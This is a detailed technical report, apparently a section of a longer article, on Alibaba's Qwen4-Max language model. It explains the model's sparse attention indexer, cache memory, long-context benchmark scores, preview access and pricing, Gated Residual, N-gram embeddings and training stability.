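For the millionth token of an input, the indexer scores 250,000 blocks, and attention then reads about 0.2% of the text. Over a whole million-token prompt, attention makes about 2 billion comparisons per head in each layer, down from about 500 billion. But the indexer computes about 125 billion block scores over that prompt for each of its four queries. Each score takes little compute, and there are only four index queries per token, but the number of scores still grows with the square of the prompt's length. LMSYS points out that beyond a few thousand tokens, the indexer determines how much compute the layer needs, rather than the attention that follows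 it.

In tests on real chips, Qiu and colleagues found that at a million tokens the new attention layer was 7.6 times as fast as full attention at reading a prompt and 4.9 times as fast at writing a reply. The speedup began at about 64,000 tokens, so someone asking a short question would not notice any difference. These figures cover only the attention layers. If those layers had taken up 60% of the time needed to read a prompt (an assumed share), a 7.6-fold speedup in them would let the whole model read the prompt only about 2.1 times as fast.

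#### Training the indexer

An untrained indexer would select blocks at random, and the rest of the model would learn from the wrong passages. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained Flash-Next with full attention first and added the indexer late, in two stages.

In the first stage, they trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps and about 2 billion tokens, using full attention as the target. For each token, the software added up the full-attention weights from all heads and took the highest total in each block of four tokens. It then adjusted the indexer until its scores followed the same pattern. Using the highest total rather than the average keeps an important token from being missed because its three neighbours are unimportant.

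Switching to sparse attention at that point made the model clearly worse, because the other layers had not been trained to use so little of the text. So the team trained the whole model and the indexer together for another 8,000 steps, roughly 200 billion tokens, with attention limited to the selected blocks. By the end, the error in predicting the next token differed from that of a full-attention version by only about 0.0001. All the training texts in both stages were 256,000 tokens long, a quarter of the length Alibaba advertises.

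The indexer also has to work with speculative decoding, in which a small extra module guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. Running the indexer for every guess would use up much of the time this saves. Flash-Next reuses one selection of blocks for each series of guesses, since the relevant blocks rarely change within three or four tokens. In tests with four guesses at a time, the model produced an average of 4.07 tokens per check, compared with 4.06 with full attention.

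### DeepSeek's version, and the layer Alibaba replaced

The idea of a separate indexer came from DeepSeek, which used one in its V3.2 model in 2025. As *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains, DeepSeek's indexer scores every earlier token individually, and attention then runs on the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer also gives each of its index queries a weight that depends on the current token, whereas Qwen adds the results together without weighting them.

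The main difference is that Qwen's method scores tokens in blocks of four, so at a million tokens it needs 250,000 scores where DeepSeek's needs a million. This makes Qwen's selection coarser. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek's method can pick any 2,048 tokens in a document, while Qwen's can pick at most 512 blocks of four neighbouring tokens. For most purposes that is a small loss, since a useful fact usually takes up several tokens in a row.

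Qiu and colleagues also tried having two neighbouring attention layers share one selection. On a 35-billion-parameter model, blocks of four matched full attention on a long-text test and cut the indexer's running time to about a quarter. Sharing a selection only halved the time, and the model scored lower. Qwen models have three Gated DeltaNet layers between successive attention layers, so two attention layers may well need different passages.

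MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already published a design that selects blocks. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a 109-billion-parameter model with this design performed about as well as one with full attention and needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens. On Nvidia's H800 chips, that made attention 14.2 times as fast for reading and 7.6 times as fast for writing. These speedups are larger than Qwen's, but the two teams used different models and software as their baselines, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. Alibaba's claims are still easier to believe because a second company got similar results from the same basic idea.

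Researchers have already started to reduce the indexer's computation. *Spin* (Fu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores from earlier steps to predict which blocks will matter, so the indexer doesn't have to go through the whole cache for every new token. This raised output speed by up to 13.9% over attention that was already sparse, without a loss of quality.

Qwen3.8-Max uses full attention in 23 layers, each with 64 heads according to Vultr, a cloud company that hosts it. With 256 numbers per key and value, attention needs about 1.5 × 10^12 operations for the millionth token, eight times as many as the 95 billion active parameters require. If those layers used Flash-Next's indexer and budget instead, they would need about 9 × 10^9 operations, a 170-fold reduction and only 5% of what the active parameters require. The measured speedups are far smaller, probably in part because chips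 do long, regular multiplications much more efficiently than they rank 250,000 scores and then fetch 512 scattered pieces of memory.

### The cache at a million tokens

Qwen Sparse Attention doesn't shrink the key-value cache. Any passage might become relevant later, so the layer has to keep the keys and values of every token, including those it has never selected. It also stores index keys, which take up a little more memory. The memory saving comes from the Gated DeltaNet layers, which have no growing cache.

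Qwen4-35B-A3B, the small open model that followed in December, makes a convenient example. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model at home, gives its context window as 1,048,576 tokens. The calculation below borrows its other dimensions from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an older model with the same total and active parameter counts, so the results are estimates. For that model, Qwen lists 40 layers, ten of which use attention. Each attention layer has two heads that store keys and values, with 256 numbers in each key or value. At two bytes per number, one layer stores this much for each token:

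2 (key and value) × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 2,048 bytes

For a full context window, the total depends on how many layers use attention:

- Attention in every layer: 40 × 2,048 bytes × 1,048,576 tokens ≈ 85.9 GB
- Attention in every fourth layer: 10 × 2,048 bytes × 1,048,576 tokens ≈ 21.5 GB

The memory tables in the other 30 layers take up about 1 MB each, or 31 MB in total, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. With Flash-Next's settings, the index keys would add about 0.7 GB.

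Even at the smaller figure, a single document that fills the window would need about as much memory as a compressed copy of the model. Unsloth's compressed versions of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which use about four bits per parameter, take up 20.5 to 24.7 GB with the lookup table left on disk. A powerful home computer could hold both the model and the document. With attention in every layer, the document alone would need more memory than an 80 GB data-center chip has.

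Nobody outside Alibaba can do this calculation for Qwen4-Max, because the company hasn't disclosed the number of layers, the number of heads, the size of the keys and values, the size of the indexer's blocks or how many blocks each layer keeps. It has disclosed the parameter counts, the million-token window and the pattern of layers. If Qwen4-Max had the same layers and heads as Qwen3.8-Max, a million tokens would still take up about 94 GB, plus 1.5 GB for the index, so the new model would need far less computation but no less memory. But Alibaba cut the active parameters from 95 billion to 71 billion, so some of the dimensions have probably changed.

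### What the model may miss

The two types of layer lose information in different ways. A Gated DeltaNet layer cannot recover what it overwrites in its memory. If an attention layer's indexer skips an important block, the text stays in the cache, and the layer may select it for the next token. Each attention layer also makes its own selection, so one layer may select a passage that another skips.

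The indexer is most likely to miss a passage when its link to the question is hard to see in advance. The indexer compares short, averaged keys, so one telling word may not stand out among its three neighbours. Questions that depend on very many passages could also be a problem. If a user asks for the total of 5,000 invoices spread through a long file, each layer reads at most 2,051 tokens at a time, so it can't read all the invoices at once. The model can still work through the file in stages and write down subtotals, but that takes more output tokens.

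Qiu and colleagues compared Flash-Next with a version that had full attention in every fourth layer. On eight benchmarks with short inputs, Flash-Next, the sparse version, averaged 76.8% and the other 75.9%, so the change did no visible harm to everyday use. They also ran two tests on long texts. In RULER, the model has to find or combine facts planted in a long text. In MRCR, which is harder, it has to reproduce the answer to a particular one of eight very similar requests in a long conversation.

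| Test | Length in tokens | Full attention | Qwen Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | up to 128,000 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| RULER | 128,000–256,000 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| RULER | 256,000–512,000 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| RULER | 512,000–1 million | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| MRCR | 128,000 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| MRCR | 256,000 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| MRCR | 512,000 | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| MRCR | 1 million | 20.7 | 26.4 |

The sparse version was about one point worse on MRCR up to 256,000 tokens and clearly better beyond that, which is surprising because it attends to fewer tokens. One possible explanation is that full attention gives a tiny weight to each of several hundred thousand irrelevant tokens, and together these outweigh the relevant passage. The team did not test this.

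The table shows that the indexer lowered scores very little. It doesn't show the effect of the fixed-size memories, because both versions had Gated DeltaNet in the other three quarters of their layers. The team's only comparison with a model that used attention in every layer used short benchmarks.

Both versions' scores on MRCR collapse after 256,000 tokens, which matters more to users. The drop hardly shows in the RULER scores, so a customer who saw only those would think that the model used its whole window well. It comes just past the length of the training texts. Flash-Next's native window is 262,144 tokens, and users reach a million only by stretching the model's position encoding. Qwen4-35B-A3B has a native window of a million tokens, so the newer models may do better on long inputs, but Flash-Next's results give no evidence of that.

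## November 11 to 27, 2026: the preview, its limits and the price

Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on November 11, 2026, giving customers their first chance to use a Qwen4 model. Developers selected it with the identifier qwen4-max-preview. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reported that it accepted text, images and video and had a context window of a million tokens. Alibaba planned to run the preview for two weeks, until November 25. The general release came five days after the preview opened, so the two versions overlapped for nine days.

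### Access by subscription

Alibaba immediately put the preview into four of its own products: the Qwen app, QwenStudio, QwenWork for office tasks and Qoder for programming. To call the model from other software, developers needed a Token Plan, Alibaba's subscription for model use. Seyfferth (2026), in *Alibaba öffnet Qwen4-Max als zweiwöchige Vorschau*, told companies in German-speaking countries that there was no other way to access the model.

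A Token Plan subscriber pays a monthly fee for a quota of credits, and each request uses credits at a rate that depends on the model. The same credits work for text, image and speech models, including some from rivals such as DeepSeek. QwenCloud's *Token Plan* (2026) advertises the subscription as about 40% cheaper than paying by the token. In July, individual plans cost 39, 139 or 499 yuan a month (roughly $6, $21 and $74), and a team seat cost 150 to 1,398 yuan, according to *阿里Token Plan个人版发布，Qwen3.8-Max预览版同步上线* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Those prices included introductory discounts of 17% to 35%.

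Alibaba added two more discounts for the preview. Token Plan users paid 20% of the normal rate, and new users paid half of that, or 10%, 凤凰网 reported. The discounts had been larger for the Qwen3.8-Max preview in July, when that model used 10% of the normal credits by day and, for individual subscribers, 2% at night. Alibaba had not yet published a price for Qwen4-Max, so nobody could convert its discounted rates into dollars per token.

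凤凰网's *阿里预告Qwen4即将发布* (2026) reported that Alibaba had also not disclosed, among other things, the number of parameters, the training data or any plans for open weights. The company said the model had made progress on several tests of practical work, but it did not name the tests, give scores or compare the results with Qwen3.8-Max. Five days later it published the parameter counts and scores, but not the weights.

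Alibaba's platform defines a preview as a version for trying out new abilities and collecting feedback. The company may keep updating it, and a stable version for commercial use comes later. Anyone who built on qwen4-max-preview therefore could not be sure the model would behave the same way a week later.

### How much the model can read and write

TrustList's *Qwen4-Max launch* (2026), a software directory entry, cites Alibaba Cloud's documentation for the preview's limits. The context window was 1,000,000 tokens. The output limit was 393,216 tokens, shared between the reasoning and the answer. Thinking mode was on by default.

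Qwen3.8-Max had separate limits of 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the answer. These add up to exactly 393,216, Qwen4-Max's combined limit, so Alibaba seems to have merged the two allowances without raising the total. On hard problems, this can leave less room for the answer. If Qwen4-Max reasons for 350,000 tokens, it has at most 43,216 left, about a third of what Qwen3.8-Max allowed for an answer.

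But if the model reasons very little, the answer could be up to three times as long as before, unless Alibaba caps answer length separately. A full 393,216 tokens would be about 295,000 English words, or nearly four novels. At the 208 tokens per second that *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives for that older model, writing them would take 31 minutes.

Input and output probably have to fit in the context window together, as they did with Qwen3.7-Max. If so, no single request could reach the advertised maximums for both. A request could use the full output limit only if its input was at most 606,784 tokens, and an input of 950,000 tokens would leave 50,000 for the reasoning and the answer combined.

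Old reasoning can also take up space in the context window during a long conversation. Qwen3.8-Max kept its reasoning text from one turn to the next by default, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. If Qwen4-Max does the same, an agent that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning at each step will fill half the window with reasoning in 100 steps.

#### Limiting or switching off the reasoning

Since the Qwen3 generation, Alibaba's developer interface has had two settings that control reasoning. The enable_thinking setting turns it on or off, and thinking_budget sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens. When a model reaches that maximum, the software ends the reasoning and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. A low budget saves money and leaves more tokens for the answer, but it can cut the model off in the middle of a calculation.

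Qwen3.8-Max also had four reasoning levels: none, low, medium and xhigh. Xhigh was the default, so developers who changed nothing got the most expensive setting. Alibaba reported results for Qwen4-Max at two levels, High and Xhigh, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews. Developers can still turn thinking off, since TrustList gives prices with thinking on and off. The prices are the same, so turning it off saves money only because the model writes no reasoning tokens.

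All these output limits come from the preview's documentation. Alibaba had not yet published a separate page for the general version when it came out, so TrustList advised customers to check the output limit in Alibaba's console before relying on it.

### Early trials

The first reviewers had no benchmark scores, so they gave the preview tasks whose results they could judge by eye. 三北 (2026) began *实测千问4预览版*, a review for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, with a popular informal test that asks for an animation of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model has to write a program that draws the scene and fits the bird, the pedals and the wheels together. The pedals and wheels turned correctly, and the sliders for speed, wing beats and zoom worked, but the road markings moved in the wrong direction.

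The second test was a simulation of a train falling off a broken bridge into water. Each carriage collided with its surroundings as a separate object, the program produced sounds for the crash and the water, and the user could change the speed and gravity. 三北 found the simulation more detailed than what many comparable models produced.

Results got worse as tasks combined more kinds of media and more steps. In some videos, the subtitles did not match the pictures, and some details broke the laws of physics. Qwen4-Max writes only text, so the Qwen app must have used other models to produce the footage. These mistakes may come from those models or from the way the app connects them. 三北 still thought the preview did better than expected at carrying a job through to a finished product.

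新智元, another Chinese technology outlet, was more enthusiastic in *阿里新一代大模型曝光，全球开发者抢测Qwen4* (2026). Its reviewers ran the preview through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and showed two results. One was a dungeon game in which an explorer carries a torch through stone rooms, with counters for health, keys and treasure chests. The other was a marble machine with brass tracks and a lift that returns the marbles to the top. Users could turn the view, stop the lift or click on a marble to follow it along the track.

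The reviewers praised both and reported no faults. But two attractive results are weak evidence when readers don't know how many attempts came before them or what another model would have produced from the same request. 三北's mixed findings are more useful because they include failures. Games and animations start from a short request, so none of these tests shows how well the model reads a million tokens.

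The preview may also have changed before the general release. A user called AJ asked the released version for a miniature seaside scene with a boardwalk, boats and parasols. 一水 (2026) reported in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* that AJ thought the released version built 3D scenes better than the preview and left fewer gaps between small parts. The difference could be a real improvement after five days of work, or it could be chance, since a model gives a different result each time it gets the same request.

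### Prices at general release

On November 16, Alibaba began selling Qwen4-Max by the token. International customers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. For cached input, they pay $0.075. Input and output prices fell with both Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, but the price of cached input fell only with Qwen4-Max. The table gives prices per million tokens:

| Model | Released | Input | Cached input | Output |
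|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $7.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | $1.50 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Input and output cost 25% less than on Qwen3.8-Max, and cached input costs 70% less. EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026) reports the same 25% difference in Alibaba's Singapore listing. Prices in the Beijing region are about 6% lower, at $1.413 for input and $4.24 for output. Cached input there costs as little as 0.5 yuan (about $0.07) per million tokens, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

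The price per token is the same for inputs of any length up to a million tokens, whereas Alibaba charged more per token for long requests to Qwen3-Max.

Cached input used to cost an eighth as much as new input and now costs a twentieth. The new attention layers may have made this possible, since they read only selected blocks of cached text. Alibaba could also be accepting a lower margin to attract developers of agents, who use cached input the most.

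#### Rivals

Google charges $7.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which it released a few days before Qwen4-Max, according to TrustList. FourWeekMBA, a business site that Stan cites, put Qwen4-Max's output price 91% below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Astra would cost about $50 per million output tokens.

Using fewer tokens can offset a higher price per token. Counting only output, Gemini 4 Hydrogen would cost the same per job as Qwen4-Max if it used 40% fewer tokens, which is quite possible. GPT-6 Astra would have to use about one-eleventh as many tokens as Qwen4-Max, so it almost certainly costs more for the same work. These comparisons don't account for differences in quality.

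The price per token also fell with Qwen3.8-Max, but the cost per task rose because that model generated far more tokens. Qwen4-Max uses fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max, so its cost per task has fallen by much more than 25% on both Alibaba's own test and the Intelligence Index.

#### What one long request costs

Suppose a customer sends 600,000 tokens, about six novels' worth of text, and the model uses its full output limit of 393,216 tokens:

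- Input: 600,000 × $1.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.90
- Output: 393,216 × $4.50 / 1,000,000 = $1.77
- Total: $2.67

If the input is already cached, it costs less than five cents and the total falls to about $1.81. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the output, which was two thirds of the original price.

Most questions about a long document need a much shorter reply, so the table also includes a request with the same input but only 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

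| Input | Output | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000, new | 393,216 | $3.56 | $2.67 |
| 600,000, cached | 393,216 | $2.51 | $1.81 |
| 600,000, new | 5,000 | $1.23 | $0.92 |
| 600,000, cached | 5,000 | $0.18 | $0.07 |

The new model is 25% to 28% cheaper in the first three cases and about 60% cheaper in the last. A lawyer who asks twenty short questions about the same contracts would save far more from the lower cache price than from the lower list price.

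#### Paying for the cache

Customers also pay to put text into the cache. TrustList gives a price of $1.875 per million tokens to keep it there for five minutes and $3 for an hour, compared with $1.50 for ordinary input. Using the same million tokens twice costs $3.00 in input without a cache, $1.95 with the five-minute cache and $3.075 with the one-hour cache. The five-minute cache therefore saves money from the second use and the one-hour cache from the third.

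Agents gain the most, since each step sends the whole record of earlier steps again. Take an agent that works for 450 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to the record each time. (This roughly matches the earlier estimate for Alibaba's Alzheimer's demonstration.) The record ends up at 900,000 tokens, but over the whole job the agent sends earlier text amounting to

2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 449) ≈ 202 million tokens.

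Without a cache, reading all this would cost about $303. With caching, it costs about $15 at Qwen4-Max's price and about $51 at Qwen3.8-Max's. The new text at each step adds only a few dollars, so in this example, whether the job is affordable depends far more on the cached price than on the list price for input.

These figures hold only if the record is still in the cache at every step. If the agent runs a ten-minute test, a five-minute cache may expire before the result comes back. Storing 900,000 tokens again would then cost about $1.69. A few such delays make little difference, but an agent that often waits for slow tools would do better with the one-hour cache.

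### The end of the preview

With the general release, developers could pay for Qwen4-Max by the token or through a Token Plan. Those already testing the preview had nine days to switch before its planned end on November 25. TrustList advised them to run their own prompts on both versions before switching, rather than assume the two would behave alike.

Alibaba retired the preview but did not block its old identifier. Kowalski (2026), in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing*, reported on November 27 that calls to qwen4-max-preview still went through and now used credits at the standard Qwen4-Max rate. Software that still contained the old name kept working, so its owners might not notice the change until they saw their credit balance. If the launch discounts had lasted until the switch, the same call would have become five times as expensive for existing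 subscribers and ten times as expensive for new ones. Kowalski recommended comparing the credits used per task before and after the change.

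## November 16, 2026: the rest of the new design and how it was trained

Alibaba's launch post for the general release describes three changes to the architecture. One is the attention design that Alibaba first used in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The others are Gated Residual, which changes how layers pass information to one another, and N-gram embeddings, which store learned information about short sequences of tokens. The post gives no detailed formulas, according to PyTorchKR. The best source for those is *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team's August paper on Flash-Next, a model about a twentieth the size of Qwen4-Max.

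### What the parameter count leaves out

Qwen4-Max's main body, or backbone, has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max. The number active for each token fell from 95 billion to 71 billion, which cuts the computation per token, excluding attention, by about a quarter. Alibaba has not explained how it reduced the active parameters. It may have used fewer experts per token, smaller experts or narrower layers.

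The N-gram embeddings add 328 billion parameters, bringing the total to about 2.73 trillion. Headline counts exclude them because they need very little computation and no space on the AI chips. The model reads only a few rows of the embedding table for each token, so the table can be stored in a server's ordinary memory. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen4-Max's table takes up 656 GB, which would fill the memory of more than eight 80 GB chips.

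The omission matters more for small models:

| Model | Backbone, billions | N-gram table, billions | Table relative to backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 2,400 | 328 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 | 51 | 41% |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 | 20.5 | 59% |

Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, includes the table in the parameter count. *Millie 2* (2026), a paper about running a version of Flash-Next on phones, apparently does too, since it gives the model's size as 177 billion parameters.

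The smaller count is better for working out what chips a model needs, but one of the Qwen team's experiments suggests that the larger count is better for judging how much a model can store. The team replaced some of the experts with table entries while keeping the total number of parameters fixed. With a quarter of the parameters in the table, the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) was slightly lower, and benchmark scores hardly changed. A parameter in the table therefore seems to be about as useful as one in an extra expert, and using it takes far fewer computing resources.

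### Gated Residual

Each layer in a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and the sum is the next layer's input. This gives early results a direct path to later layers, and it gives the corrections calculated during training a direct path back. Deutscher mentions only the second role.

A single stream gets crowded. If fifty layers have each added something of similar size, the first layer's contribution is one of fifty in the mixture, and a later layer may struggle to pick it out. Gated Residual widens the stream to four parallel branches. Each layer has two parts, one for attention or Gated DeltaNet and one for the experts, and each part uses the branches like this in Flash-Next:

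1. It rescales each branch R_i to a standard size, which gives N_i.
2. A small network uses all four branches to calculate the read gates G_i. There is one gate between 0 and 1 for every number in every branch.
3. It multiplies each number by its gate and averages the branches: x = (G_1 ⊙ N_1 + G_2 ⊙ N_2 + G_3 ⊙ N_3 + G_4 ⊙ N_4) / 4. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
4. It does its normal work on x and produces an output y.
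5. It adds the output to every branch, scaled by a write gate s_i between 0 and 2: R_i becomes R_i + s_i y.

The read gates control which stored information a layer uses, and the write gates control where its output goes. Reading is controlled much more finely than writing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Flash-Next's gate network has a width of 320. By the Qwen team's formula, each branch therefore has 2,560 numbers, so each read uses 10,240 gates per token, while each write uses four. The team also tried finer write gates, but they gave almost no improvement.

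To find out what the extra branches do, the team traced where each part of a 20-layer model got its input. One branch carried information from the first layer to much later ones, and later layers barely changed it. The other three mostly connected nearby layers. The first Gated DeltaNet layer supplied 13.8% of the input to the attention part of layer 15 (counting from 0), compared with 2.0% in a model with a single stream. The same division appeared in all five models the team examined, although the design doesn't assign any branch to carry information over long distances.

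#### Hyper-connections and mHC

Gated Residual is in the same family of designs as hyper-connections, from 2024, and mHC, DeepSeek's version from 2025. Both also widen the stream, but their read gates have only one number per branch. More of their flexibility comes from a third operation, which mixes the branches together at every step.

Mixing four branches uses a 4 × 4 table of weights. Without limits on those weights, the signal can grow from layer to layer. Growth of 10% at each of 90 steps would multiply it by more than 5,000. mHC prevents this by allowing no negative weights and making every row and column add up to 1. Mixing can then move signal between branches but cannot increase the total. Gated Residual has no mixing step, so it doesn't need this rule.

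The Qwen team compared the designs in models with 25 billion parameters, trained on 560 billion tokens. In the "fixed gates" version of mHC, the gates do not change with the text. The score is the average of nine benchmarks.

| Design | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | 1.617 | 50.9% |
| mHC, fixed gates | 1.596 | 52.5% |
| mHC, gates that depend on the text | 1.594 | 54.5% |
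| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.7% |

Gated Residual and full mHC perform almost equally well. Most of the gain over a single stream comes from having four branches and gates that depend on the text, which both designs have. Gated Residual needs fewer memory reads because it skips mHC's mixing step, which requires the chip to read all four branches from memory one more time at every step.

Four branches still require moving more data than one. To reduce this, the team tried letting each part of a layer read only the two branches with the highest gates. This made almost no difference during pretraining (the main stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text), but it made the model clearly worse after its later training as an assistant. The team instead kept all four branches and stored their numbers in one byte each rather than two, with almost no loss of quality.

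### N-gram embeddings

Every language model begins by looking up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned in training that represent the tokens. The entry for "City" is the same after "New York" as after "Mexico", so the model's layers have to distinguish the two cases. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. N-gram embeddings give the model a second table, in which it looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens.

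Kellogg explains the lookup in Qwen4-35B-A3B with the phrase "New York City". When the model reaches "City", it looks up both "York City" and "New York City". It applies eight fixed formulas, called hashes, to each sequence. Each hash gives the number of one row in the table, so the model reads 16 rows. Each row has 128 numbers, and the model joins the rows into a list of 2,048 numbers. Each of the four residual branches has its own gate, which sets how much of the result to add to that branch.

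The table can't have a separate row for every sequence, so different sequences share rows. Flash-Next has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, which allows about 62 billion pairs and 1.5 × 10^16 triples, but it has only 20 million n-gram embeddings. With eight hashes, two sequences that share one row will rarely share all eight, so the model can still learn to distinguish them. The gates can also reduce the effect of a result that doesn't fit the context.

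The table contains parameters that are learned in training and do not change when the model is used. Deutscher's description of it as a kind of cache that saves the results of repeated calculations is therefore misleading.

#### Why the second layer

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can compute them before any layer runs. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetches the rows from ordinary memory while the AI chip works on the first layer. For Qwen4-35B-A3B, the 16 rows come to 4 KiB per token, or about 4 GB over a million-token prompt.

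The Qwen team tried the lookup at seven depths in a test model. The model averaged 45.4% on nine benchmarks without the lookup and between 46.6% and 47.9% with it, scoring highest when the lookup was at the second layer. Some of those differences are small enough to be chance, but the second layer also leaves time to fetch the table's rows. Splitting the table between two layers brought no consistent benefit.

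Making the table larger helped less than you would expect from the loss. In this experiment, the team kept the experts unchanged and added more and more table entries. Table size is given relative to the ordinary vocabulary. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and C-Eval is a set of exam questions in Chinese.

| Table size | Loss | MATH | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 32.5% | 66.9% |
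| 20 times | 1.553 | 37.4% | 71.8% |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 37.3% | 72.1% |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 37.0% | 73.8% |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 35.3% | 74.9% |

The loss fell every time the table grew. Scores on Chinese tests kept rising too, but the mathematics score peaked at the smallest table.

#### DeepSeek's Engram

DeepSeek had demonstrated the same basic idea with Engram, and the Qwen team's August paper credits DeepSeek's work for the way Flash-Next gates the result. The team also tried Engram's method of saving space by treating similar tokens as one, but found no consistent gain. PyTorchKR notes that the launch post for Qwen4-Max doesn't cite Engram or mHC, so outsiders can't tell how closely the flagship follows either.

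DeepSeek tested what Engram contributes by switching it off in a trained model. Kellogg reports that scores fell by 56% to 71% on factual recall but by only 7% to 19% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This fits the idea that the table holds facts while the layers do the reasoning. But mathematics scores also fell, by 38% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and by 64% on MATH.

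These figures probably overstate the table's value, because a model trained with a table learns to depend on it. The Qwen team trained a model without one from the start, and it scored 7% lower on GSM8K and 13% lower on MATH than the model with a table 50 times the size of the vocabulary. The two teams used different models, but the gap between their results is large. Layers that never had a table seem to learn most of what it would have supplied.

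### Predicting several tokens at once

Qwen4-Max also has a multi-token prediction module, which makes the guesses in speculative decoding. Guessing saves time because a language model otherwise runs all its layers once for each token it writes, and spends much of that time reading parameters from memory.

Suppose the reply so far is "The capital of France" and the module guesses "is", "Paris", "and", "it". The main model processes all four together. If its own predictions match the first two guesses but it predicts a full stop after "Paris", it keeps "is Paris", adds the full stop and discards the rest, so one pass produces three tokens instead of one. Because the main model checks every guess, a wrong guess wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse.

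With four guesses, a pass can produce at most five tokens. Flash-Next averaged 4.30 tokens per pass on mathematics problems and 3.47 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where the next word is harder to predict. The speedup is smaller than these averages because making the guesses also takes time. In a mixture of experts, tokens checked together may also need different experts, so the chip has to read more parameters.

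Flash-Next's module has one layer, and Qwen lists a separate 2-billion-parameter module for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba's diagram of Qwen4-Max shows such a module, but PyTorchKR's account doesn't give its size or the number of tokens it guesses.

### A training run without loss spikes

During pretraining, the loss should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. A bad spike can ruin the model and force the team to go back to an earlier saved copy, which wastes a lot of expensive computing time for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The Qwen team reported that Qwen4-Max's pretraining had no loss spikes. The published loss curve falls from around 1.8 to about 1.04.

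Nobody outside Alibaba can check the full record, but the experiments for Flash-Next make the claim believable. The team stress-tested a 25-billion-parameter model by making each training step change the parameters four times as much as is ideal. It counted a spike whenever the loss was more than 0.1 above the median of the surrounding steps. The older Qwen3.5 design spiked on 183 of every 10,000 steps. With Gated Residual and Muon, a newer method for calculating parameter changes, there were no spikes. Muon accounts for part of that improvement, but the gate also helps without it. In a separate test with the older method at three times the ideal step size, adding only the kind of gate that Gated Residual uses cut spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps.

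A smooth run saves money, but it doesn't show that the finished model is good.

### Bits per byte

For quality, the team measured bits per byte on Qwen4-Max-Base, the model as it was after pretraining. The measure shows how well a model predicts text it is given:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p_1 + log₂ p_2 + … + log₂ p_N) / B

Here p_1 to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes. If a model gives a probability of 1/8 to a token that is five bytes long, that token counts as 3 bits, or 0.6 bits per byte. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently.

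Qwen4-Max-Base scored about 5% to 13% lower than Qwen3.8-Max-Base, where lower is better, in all four areas the team tested: knowledge, code, question answering, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). On knowledge, the score fell 13.2%, from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte. Over 100 bytes, roughly one sentence, the difference is 7.4 bits, which means the new model assigns the correct text about 170 times the probability that the old one did. Qwen4-Max-Base also scored lower than GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K3.1-Pro in every area.

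The test sets are Alibaba's own, so outsiders can't check whether similar texts were in the training data or whether the selection favours Qwen models. This weakens the comparison with rivals more than the comparison with Qwen3.8-Max-Base, since a bias towards Qwen would help both Qwen models.

The improvement in actual use may also be smaller than 5% to 13% suggests. Bits per byte is essentially the loss in different units, and the team's experiments showed that a larger n-gram table keeps lowering the loss after most benchmark scores have stopped rising. Qwen4-Max has an n-gram table, which its predecessor lacked, so part of the gain may come from better prediction of common phrases. That doesn't necessarily help the model finish a difficult task.

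### What Alibaba has not disclosed

The horizontal axis of the published loss curve runs from 0% to 100% of training, so it doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on. Without that number, outsiders can't usefully estimate the computation used. By the common rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Qwen4-Max would have needed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3-Max. But the real number of tokens could easily be twice as high. Outsiders also can't tell whether Qwen4-Max learned more from each token than Qwen3-Max or was trained on more tokens.

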